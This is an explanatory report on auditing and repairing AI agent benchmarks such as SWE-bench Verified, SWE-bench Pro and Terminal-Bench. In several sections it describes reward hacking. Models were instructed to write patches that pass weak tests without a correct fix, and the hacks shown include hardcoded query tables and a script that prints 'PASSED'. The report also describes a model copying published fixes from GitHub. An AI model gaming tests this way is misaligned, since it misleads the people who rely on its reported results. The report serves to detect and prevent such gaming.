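Belenky and colleagues trained a small model on the cleaned data as a cheaper alternative to the LLM judge. It reached an AUC of 0.95, about the same as the judge on the same runs, but a version trained only on commands and their output reached 0.76. The training and test tasks did not overlap, so the detector had not just memorised which tasks were hackable. But all the hacks in the data came from agents that were told to hack, and agents that hack without being told to may leave different traces.

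### Comparing supposed exploits with the correct fix

An agent told to cheat may solve the task properly by mistake. The terminal audit relied mainly on an LLM judge to filter out such runs. In the November 2026 version of the study, Rajan instead ran the attackers' patches. The study used 49 of the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and these tasks come from only two projects. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests that the repair had to pass and, in most runs, the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, with a warning that the exploit must not be that fix. It proposed up to three patches for each task.

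Every patch that passed went through two checks. A program compared its text with the developers' fix, ignoring spacing and comments. If the texts differed, a script written by Claude Opus 5.5 ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the fix:

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Differs on a case that the bug report describes |
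|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the developers' fix (average of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Without the comparison, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6%, because on three of the 14 tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the developers' fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could see what to avoid. The model labelled one of them a "minimal true fix". A short repair may be the easiest way to pass, and the model may also remember it from training.

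The hackable column has the opposite weakness, because it also counts valid alternatives to the developers' fix. The last column counts only differences on cases the bug report mentions. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) to have a real hack, but nobody has read Sonnet 5.5's.

### Do models score higher on hackable tasks?

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than similar tasks with sound tests. Rajan checked this against the results of 134 public SWE-bench submissions. For each submission, Rajan compared the pass rate on hackable tasks with the pass rate on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult, then pooled the differences. Submissions scored 28.6 points higher on average on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, and 130 of the 134 scored higher on those tasks.

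The agreement among submissions is less impressive than it sounds, because all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If a few of the hackable tasks happen to be easy, nearly every submission will show a gap. A better test is to label random tasks as hackable 2,000 times, matching the real ones on some property, and see how often chance produces a gap as large:

| Random tasks matched on | How often chance gives a gap of 28.6 points |
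|---|---|
| Difficulty rating | At most 1 in 2,000 |
| Difficulty rating and size of the developers' fix | At most 1 in 2,000 |
| Difficulty rating and whether Sonnet 5.5 could pass the task at all | 9% |

The last control removes most of the effect. All 28 hackable tasks are among the 32 for which Sonnet 5.5 found any passing patch, and the gap for those 32 is almost as large, at 27.1 points. Tasks that one model can pass by any means are easier for other models too, whether or not their tests are weak.

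Combining the three attacker runs gives a clearer signal. For the 29 tasks hacked in at least two runs, the gap is 30.9 points, and under the strictest control a gap that large would occur by chance 1.4% of the time. Rajan calls the effect real but modest. That may overstate the evidence, because 1.4% was the smallest of six such probabilities, and the result would no longer be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

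This comparison also cannot confirm that an audit identified the right tasks. Sonnet 4's 14 unchecked flags produced a gap of 14.1 points, with 123 of 134 submissions in the expected direction. The gap fell to 7.6 points when Rajan removed the three tasks that passed only with the correct fix.

### What a hackability rate measures

A hackability rate is the share of tasks on which a particular attacker, given certain information and a certain number of attempts, got the verifier to accept a result that a particular check classified as wrong. Changing any of these conditions can change the rate more than changing the benchmark would. In Rajan's study, a stronger attacker raised the rate from 22.4% to 57.8%, and withholding the developers' fix lowered it to 32.0%.

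Attackers also hack more tasks when they can see the verifier's code. For an experiment in repairing verifiers, Zeng and colleagues selected 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and gave each attacker three attempts per task before the repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the attackers in the original audit, hacked 37% of the tasks without seeing the code and 95% when it could see it. Claude Opus 5 hacked 87% without the code and 100% with it. It is therefore easy to underestimate a task's weakness when the attacker has to guess what the verifier checks.

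The rate also depends on which part of the system the attacker may target. The hacks in Terminal Wrench are specific to individual tasks, while *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports flaws in the shared design of benchmarks that expose almost every task at once. It rates at least 90% of tasks as hackable in Terminal-Bench and in all but one of the other benchmarks it audited. This is consistent with the 14 hackable tasks of 89 in Terminal Wrench, because one flaw in the shared scoring program counts against all 89.

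None of these rates measures how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to. On DeepSWE, Rajan found a hack for 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%), while a strict review confirmed errors in only 0.9% of the passing leaderboard patches it covered. Developers need the first kind of figure to decide which tasks to repair, while leaderboard readers need the second. A single run also understates how many tasks can be hacked. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in its three runs, but 35 different tasks across all three.

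## Auditing whole benchmarks with and without trajectories

Reading runs, testing submissions and attacking verifiers all require agents to attempt the tasks first, but some faults are visible before then. For example, the billing task's test requires the first person to pay the odd cent, which the instruction doesn't mention. An auditing agent looks for such faults by comparing the test with the instruction for every task in a benchmark.

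### How an auditing agent works

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest audit of this kind in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They are a different group from the one that built PatchDiff. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two agents. A collector downloads the benchmark and records each task's instruction, the locations of its tests, reference solution and environment files, and notes on how scoring works. An auditor (Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent) then reads each task's files in a new session and reports any mismatch between the instruction and the verifier's requirements.

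Every finding has the same fields. For the billing task it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | Instruction (the other categories are environment and evaluation) |
| Severity | 1, minor |
| Claim | The test accepts only 34, 33 and 33, but the instruction doesn't specify who pays the odd cent |
| Why it matters | The test rejects a correct repair that charges the last person |
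| Evidence | The paths of the instruction and the test file |
| Suggested fix | Name the first person in the instruction, or accept any order |

The auditor chooses a severity by imagining five experienced developers who see only the instruction. The severity is 0 if most of them would reliably write a passing solution, 1 if they could work out what the tests require with some effort, and 2 if no amount of expertise would be enough. A task that is clear but very hard therefore scores 0. The rule is meant to separate ambiguity from difficulty, but it relies on the model's judgment of how imagined developers would perform.

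In static mode, the auditor sees only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads the test output, the agent's final submission and the full trajectory. A static audit cost about $0.60 per task on average, or roughly $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark.

### Major issues in a quarter of the tasks

Wang and colleagues took 168 benchmarks from the release reports of five leading models and from the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track. In static mode, the auditor examined 34,285 tasks. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

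The 25.7% average does not represent agent benchmarks well, because only 47 of the 168 benchmarks cover coding or agent tasks. The rate was 42.2% for safety benchmarks, 41.5% for medical ones, 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks, and 14.1% for coding. A few benchmarks in which almost every task was flagged also raise the average, including BenchmarkCards (197 of 200) and ClinBench (195 of 200). In these cases, either the whole benchmark shares one fault or the auditor misunderstood how it works.

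Rates for well-known agent benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many software tools) | 108 | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% | 7.2% |

The static audit's figure for SWE-bench Verified is probably too low. Rajan reports that OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct solutions on at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks, or about 82 tasks. The static audit reported an issue of any severity on only 57 tasks in the whole benchmark. Even if all 57 were among OpenAI's 82, the static audit missed at least 25.

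### Checking the findings against people

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed changes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four tasks that needed only routine maintenance, such as more memory, and split the other changes into 21 issues. The trajectory audit identified the same cause for 14 of the 21 (67%) and part of the problem for three more. One of the matches involved a task about running Windows 3.11 in an emulator. The instruction asked for a way to control the keyboard from outside, but the test checked for it at one file path the instruction did not mention.

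One of the 21 issues, a test that downloads data while grading, was not part of the maintainers' changes, so a stricter count is 13 of 20. The audit missed four issues, including leftover installation files that let agents cheat. The comparison covers only issues the maintainers already knew about, and the audit may do worse on issues nobody has noticed.

Reviewers also judged samples of the findings directly:

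| Findings reviewed | Number | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified only | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The 73% and 92% figures come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them can't be read as the effect of trajectories. The samples are also small, with 95% intervals of about 60% to 83% and 75% to 98%. The reviewers started from the auditor's written argument, which may have made them more likely to agree. They still rejected some findings, including the auditor's claim that the verifier for one Toolathlon task accepted only a link to a personal copy of a model, although the instructions asked for official sources.

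### What recorded runs add

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without agent trajectories. With trajectories, the share of tasks with a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher on average, and the share with only minor issues was 2.4 points lower. Some tasks probably moved from minor to major once the auditor could see how a gap in the instructions affected a run.

On average, static mode also reported 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode reported, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. The average excludes AIME, a small set of maths problems. According to Wang and colleagues, two kinds of fault emerge only with trajectories: contamination while a task is running and environment drift, in which something the task depends on changes after release. In the Terminal-Bench 2 task `protein-assembly`, for example, a public protein database changed how it reports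 certain residues, which broke the reference solution without requiring any change to the task's own files.

Static mode was better at finding ambiguous metadata and leaked tests, even though the trajectory auditor can read the files too. The trajectory auditor may have concentrated on what the agents did and looked less carefully at the files. If so, running both modes is better than relying on the one with more evidence. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary variation, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The comparison did not include a second static audit of the same tasks, which would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to this variation.

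In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also test what runs add. Their tool, BenchGuard, sends a task's instruction, reference solution, verifier and environment to a language model in a single call and asks it to find inconsistencies. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, several rounds of human review had missed that the instruction named a recording made at 1,000 Hz while the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 Hz.

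Tu and colleagues then repeated the audits with evidence from agents. On ScienceAgentBench they added the program that an agent had written, and on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, they added a summary of the agent's run. The number of known issues that each model matched exactly changed as follows:

| Model | ScienceAgentBench (12 issues): files only → with program | BIXBench (24 issues): files only → with summary |
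|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 → 11 | 13 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 → 10 | 12 → 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 → 10 | 8 → 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 → 8 | 11 → 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 → 7 | 9 → 8 |
| All five together | 11 → 12 | 20 → 21 |

The full programs helped four of the five models, while the summaries helped two and hurt two. A program shows how an agent understood the task, and a short summary may leave out the detail that would expose a fault. On BIXBench, using several models helped more than adding runs. The best single model found 13 issues from the files, and all five together found 20.

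The ScienceAgentBench results are weaker evidence because BenchGuard found the 12 issues before the benchmark's creators confirmed them, whereas experts working independently found the 24 BIXBench issues. On BIXBench, the five models also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 that matched no known issue, which left five possible new faults. In one, which all five models reported and the experts missed, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned.

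Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit in the same setting with Claude Opus 4.6. It found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, against BenchGuard's 13, and 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench issues, the same as BenchGuard. BenchGuard cost about $0.12 per task with that model. Auto Benchmark Audit, which lets an agent explore the files, cost several times as much and found only two more issues across the two benchmarks.

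### Does removing flagged tasks raise scores by 10%?

Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raises average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. They conclude that faulty tasks severely distort measurements of ability, but that doesn't follow from the rise in scores.

If an audit removes a share *f* of the tasks, an agent's score changes by

*f* × (*p*_kept − *p*_removed)

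where *p*_kept and *p*_removed are its pass rates on the tasks that remain and those that go. The score rises whenever the agent did worse on the removed tasks, whether they were broken or just hard. The highest-scoring SWE-bench Verified submission in the analysis went from 79.2% to 90.8%. Working back from the rounded scores, the audit must have removed about a fifth of the 500 tasks, and this agent had passed about a third of those. Removing a fifth of the tasks because they were hard would have had much the same effect.

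The auditor might flag hard tasks because, in trajectory mode, it has access to which runs failed. Its prompt instructs it to decide "whether failures (or even passes) reveal issues in the benchmark itself", which directs attention to failures. The rubric does instruct it not to treat an agent's mistakes as flaws in the task.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues test whether the additional flags from trajectory mode are merely a reaction to the agent's failures. They divide the tasks by whether the agent passed and whether the auditor reported a major issue, and compare the two modes. If so, they argue, the flags in trajectory mode would fall almost entirely on failed tasks. But on most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode also flagged a fair number of passed tasks, sometimes more than static mode did.

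This rules out an auditor that only repeats the score, but it doesn't rule out bias. Take an invented benchmark where an agent passes 60 tasks and fails 40:

| | Passed tasks flagged | Failed tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static mode | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Trajectory mode | 9 of 60 (15%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

Trajectory mode flags more passed tasks than static mode, so it would meet the appendix's test. But it also flags failed tasks more than twice as often as passed ones. That could be bias, or it could be correct, since broken tasks make agents fail. To tell which, people would have to check flags on passed and failed tasks separately, ideally without knowing the outcome. Another useful control would be to remove random tasks that are as hard to pass as the flagged ones. How difficulty is matched matters, because Rajan found that for hackable tasks, matching on rated difficulty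 did not explain the gap in pass rates, while matching on whether the attacking model could pass a task at all explained most of it.

The human review is better evidence than the appendix. If about 92% of the major trajectory findings on SWE-bench Verified are right, most of the tasks with those findings have real faults. But the 10% figure also depends on removing tasks with minor issues, which a competent developer can overcome by definition. When Wang and colleagues removed only tasks with major issues, the 15 highest submissions on SWE-bench Verified gained 4 to 5 points instead of 11 to 13. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gains were 3 to 9 points. These smaller gains are a fairer estimate of how much faulty tasks lower these agents' scores, but they may still be too high because the audit can't correct for the false passes it misses.

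Repairing the tasks gives a more direct test than removing them. After the ScienceAgentBench team corrected issues that BenchGuard had flagged, the published results for several small Qwen models changed by −1.9 to +2.0 points. The 1.9-point drop came from a setting whose score the faulty tasks had inflated.

### Narrower audits

BenchJack (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*) and SpecGuard (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) also work before any agent has attempted the task. Each looks for one kind of fault and backs its main claims with something others can run.

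| Tool | What it reads | What it looks for | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | All task files, and runs if available | Faults in the instruction, environment or verifier | Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of sampled major static findings |
| BenchGuard | The instruction, reference solution, verifier and environment, and an agent's program if available | Inconsistencies between them | Five models together found 20 of 24 expert-identified issues |
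| BenchJack | The benchmark's code | Ways to score without doing the tasks | A working exploit for each of ten benchmarks |
| SpecGuard | The instruction and code, with the tests translated separately | Tests that contradict the instruction | Flagged 9 of 22 naturally occurring conflicts |

BenchJack first maps the points where the scoring program handles anything that an agent can influence. It then checks the benchmark's design against eight classes of known flaw, such as answers stored within the agent's reach, and builds an exploit that must run through the benchmark's normal scoring. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an agent during an evaluation. BenchJack reported 219 flaws. A successful exploit proves that the flaws it uses are real, but some of the 219 only increase the opportunity for cheating and cannot be exploited alone. There is no independent list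 of flaws, so the number it missed is unknown. BenchJack can find flaws before any agent exploits them, whereas a judge reading trajectories can recognise a hack only after an agent has tried it. TestJack also needs a submission first, because it audits single accepted runs.

SpecGuard uses Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Suppose someone changes the billing test so that it expects 34, 33 and 34 for 100 cents:

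1. One agent reads the instruction and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that behaves as the instruction requires. Its shares add up to 100.
2. Another agent translates the test into Lean without correcting it.
3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks a proof that the specification fails the test.

SpecGuard tries to prove ¬∃*f* (*Spec*(*f*) ∧ *Test*(*f*)), which means that no program *f* can satisfy both translations. Anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the models that wrote it.

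The proof applies to the translations, which can be wrong. Lean has to compute a definite answer, so the specification must assign the odd cent to a particular person. If the specification assigned it to the last person, Lean could prove a conflict with the original billing test, which requires the first, even though the instruction allows either. SpecGuard is supposed to return "inconclusive" in such cases, but this depends on an agent noticing the ambiguity. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful to the task.

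The SpecGuard paper tests its method on SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, as in ImpossibleBench. The highest detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and the highest rate of formal proof was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper emphasises that with GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the corrupted tasks, compared with 39.8% for an LLM judge. But SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" on another 34.9%, so it detected about 57%, slightly fewer than the judge's 60%. It also raised false alarms on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge. Its advantages are that it can return "inconclusive" instead of forcing a verdict, and that it proves about half of the conflicts.

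SpecGuard did less well on conflicts that nobody had planted. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 of these from recent GitHub projects, without selecting ones that would be easy to translate, and SpecGuard flagged nine, eight of them with proofs. They restrict SpecGuard to code whose correctness depends only on inputs and outputs, which excludes tasks about side effects or concurrent programs.

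## Repairing tasks and re-scoring benchmarks

When people have confirmed a fault, the maintainers of a benchmark can rewrite the instruction, fix the environment, change the verifier, retire the task or withdraw the whole benchmark. Their choice also determines whether they can correct the scores of earlier agents or have to run those agents again:

| Remedy | In the billing task | Earlier runs |
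|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instruction | State that the first person pays the odd cent | Run the agents again, because they never read the new sentence |
| Fix the environment | Make `billing.py` writable | Run the agents again, because they could not save their repairs |
| Change the verifier | Accept the odd cent on any share | Re-score the saved code |
| Retire the task | Delete it | Recalculate the pass rate without it |
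| Withdraw the benchmark | Stop reporting its scores | Nothing to re-score |

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of SWE-bench Pro that needed both re-scoring and new runs. In one `flipt` task, every correct patch edits a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also edit. The old verifier could not apply the tests on top of the agent's edit, and two models lost 44 runs to collisions like this one. The new verifier restores the file first, and the same patch passes.

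In a task from `vuls`, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but the instruction did not say to drop the ".app" ending, so agents returned "Sample.app". Dan and colleagues added that requirement to the instruction. In new runs, all five systems they tried solved the task, which no earlier configuration had solved.

Re-scoring is possible only if the agent's finished work is still available. Coding benchmarks usually keep the patch, but the result of a terminal task may be the state of a whole container. Rajan rebuilt that state for 147 accepted Terminal-Bench 2 runs by repeating the actions recorded in their trajectories. Five of the rebuilt runs failed the verifier that had accepted the originals, so re-scoring by replay adds a few errors.

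### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by repairing the original SWE-bench. It had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three people on each, and kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

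OpenAI used recorded runs to decide what to inspect. It selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
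| The tests are too narrow, enforcing details of one implementation | 35.5% | In a problem from `pylint`, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests are too wide, checking for functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | In a problem from SymPy, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

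The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are concentrated in that group because they cause failures. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those 362 probably contain few tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 passed them consistently. However, tests that accept wrong solutions are likely to be among them, because a weak test makes a problem easy to pass. The audit therefore provides little evidence about false passes.

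Repairing the 82 problems would not have been enough, because the answers were also in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows it had learned the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework that the problem comes from.

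To measure the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns per model. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the fix and might have leaked it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI then stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

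### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI retracted that recommendation in July. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of them:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| An automatic filter reads the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests | 286 tasks flagged |
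| AI agents investigate each flagged task, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher makes the final judgement | 200 tasks broken (27.4% of 731) |
| Separately, five engineers review each flagged task | 249 tasks broken (34.1% of 731) |

The engineers formed a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automatic analysis or the transcripts. This made them less likely to simply accept the model's argument.

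OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two results. It is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the instruction doesn't specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
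- *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so incomplete work can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and agents for 4.1%. Failed runs are little help to an auditor looking for this fault, because it shows up in runs that pass.

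OpenAI blames the way both benchmarks collect their tasks. Developers write the tests in a project's history to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for benchmarks.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired their benchmark. One AI agent gathers a task's files, past runs and public bug reports. A second diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, and a third challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution. A human maintainer must approve each change.

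The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had more than one fault:

| Fault | Tasks | Rule for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the verifier disagree | 16 | Accept any solution that satisfies the task as written, and reject the rest |
| Something outside the task, such as a package or website, has changed | 12 | Remove the dependency or fix its version |
| The environment or its resource limits are inadequate | 8 | Raise the limit, typically to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier need |

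The AI agents' own flags had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against this final list. These figures probably overstate the agents' accuracy, since the maintainers drew up the list partly from the agents' reports. The agents disagreed most about whether something outside a task had changed, so the maintainers rely on rerunning the reference solution to catch such changes.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Pass rates on the 28 tasks, averaged over all the agents, moved in both directions:

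| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0% | 80.0% | Tests |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | 5.0% | 69.2% | Instruction, environment, tests and resource limits |
| `sam-cell-seg` | 0.0% | 53.3% | Instruction and tests |
| `install-windows-3.11` | 0.0% | 23.3% | Instruction and tests |
| `query-optimize` | 50.0% | 43.3% | Instruction and time limit |
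| `overfull-hbox` | 53.3% | 36.7% | Reference solution |

The last row shows a repair that removed false passes. A broken build had left the verifier of `overfull-hbox` with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted work that the repaired verifier rejects. Of the 28 tasks, 17 became easier to pass, 10 became harder and one did not change, though many of the differences are only a few points and may be due to chance. Scores on these tasks rose by an average of 13.5 points, which adds about 4 points to an average agent's score on the full benchmark.

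Individual scores moved by up to 12 points. The order of the agents hardly changed (Spearman's rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), though some agents moved up or down by as many as three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most relative to the general trend, while the two weakest agents lost points, apparently because they could not solve most of the repaired tasks. The repairs therefore matter most for comparing agents with similar scores, a common use of leaderboards.

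Even after repairing the tests and raising the resource limits, benchmark designers still have to decide how much time an agent should get. The 1.5 rule ensures only that the reference solution can finish. On version 2.1, more than half of the failed runs ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower in a generic scaffold than in OpenAI's own, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits up to 32-fold.

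### SWE-bench Pro V2

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, released a repaired version with Reflection AI in October. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which left 642. They count each task once, under the fault that its main repair addressed:

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
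| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that OpenAI estimates is broken. But for 223 of them, only the grading files changed, for example to run one package's tests instead of the whole project's. Without these, 257 tasks remain, or 35%, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Some of the 223 changes fixed real problems, such as runs that exhausted memory.

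Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the work. Those hours seem to cover mainly the 200 tasks that a late round of AI audits had flagged, at about two hours per task, so they understate the time it took to change all 480.

The audits used agents' runs as well as the task files. Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and an LLM judge attributed each failure to the agent or the task. This step flagged 39 apparently faulty tasks that comparing the files had missed, because some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

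To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing this check is much stronger evidence that a task is achievable than rerunning the reference solution. Dan and colleagues state that every revised instruction went through this check, but they don't mention it when describing a final review that changed another 116 instructions.

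They also changed how the benchmark runs. An agent can now reach only its own model over the network, and the verifier grades its patch in a fresh container. Previously, a script earned full marks without editing any code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". With internet access, one leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. It passed only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked.

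On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks, and each of the 642 tasks was passed by at least one of the systems tested. Dan and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. It is good evidence, although the fixes were public before the models were released, so a model may remember some of them. Scores this high leave almost no room to compare the best models, so the benchmark's release includes a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

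### Changing the test or the instruction

The two teams disagree about what to do when an instruction and a test conflict. Dan and colleagues never altered a test to fit an instruction, because they think weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they discarded the task. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. They argue that adding the test's expectations to the instruction tells the agent part of the solution, while loosening the test keeps the task as hard as its author intended. They contrast their approach with an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which edited the instructions of 11 tasks to match the tests.

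The better choice probably depends on what the test examines. A test that calls a function has to know its name, so the simplest repair for the `pylint` problem is to put `get_annotation` in the instruction. Maintainers can loosen a test that examines a finished result, like the one for the billing task, to accept every valid result, which also lets them re-score old runs. Dan and colleagues' rule is easier to apply consistently, but it meant losing 33 tasks whose tests were too weak, because their engineers did not write new tests.

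### What the repairs left behind

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for hacks in a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, once with only what an ordinary agent sees and once with the tests also visible. The model found a hack for 23 of the tasks. Each hack fails an additional test that the reference solution passes. In one task, the agent had to write a program that rewrites search queries, and the hack is a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, the hack is a security option that rejects only the two arguments used in the tests.

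The sample is small, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 32%, and models rather than people judged whether the patches were wrong. Another 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could not classify. Nobody has run the same attack on the original version, so it's unclear whether the repairs made the benchmark harder to hack. The result does show that weak tests remain, which is unsurprising because the engineers barely changed the existing tests.

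Terminal-Bench has the same gap. Of the 142 replayed runs that passed again, Rajan judged four, from two tasks, to be wrong, and version 2.1 fixed neither task's verifier. One of the tasks asks for an adaptive rejection sampler, a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. The verifier tests it only on the symmetrical bell curve, so it accepts a program that fails on skewed distributions. This task is one of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. They changed its instruction and reference solution but not its tests, and its pass rate rose from 31.7% to 58.3%. A repair that removes false fails can therefore leave false passes in place, and more agents may then pass with wrong solutions.

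### Checking the repair itself

Adding a test to block a known hack can go wrong in three ways. For the half-repair of `split_bill`, a new test might:

- fail on the reference solution, because its writer miscalculated the shares;
- pass on the half-repair too, because it again uses 100 cents;
- reject a correct solution, because it demands 34, 34 and 33 for 101 cents in that order.

Rajan measured the first two with the repair tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for hackable SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the tests with a clear result, 61.9% failed on the reference solution, for example because of a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. Rajan therefore added a gate that discards any test that fails on the reference solution.

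An LLM judge then decided whether each new test would block the hack it targeted. Across four versions of the experiment, the judge gave 92 verdicts of "blocks", and Rajan could check 61 of them by running the test on both the reference and the hack:

| Result of running the test | All four versions | The three versions with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the hack | 31 | 26 |
| It fails on the reference solution | 14 | 0 |
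| It passes on both and blocks nothing | 16 | 16 |

The judge was wrong on 30 of the 61 verdicts, and on 16 of 42 (38%) even with the gate. Without the gate, it judged 7 of 8 hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to compare the versions, and Sonnet 4 is an old model.

Rajan's own software also failed twice without an error message. The repair program read the hacks from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 target hacks were wrong in three of the versions. Another script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and ran the tests anyway. Both failures would have gone unnoticed if Rajan had relied on the judge.

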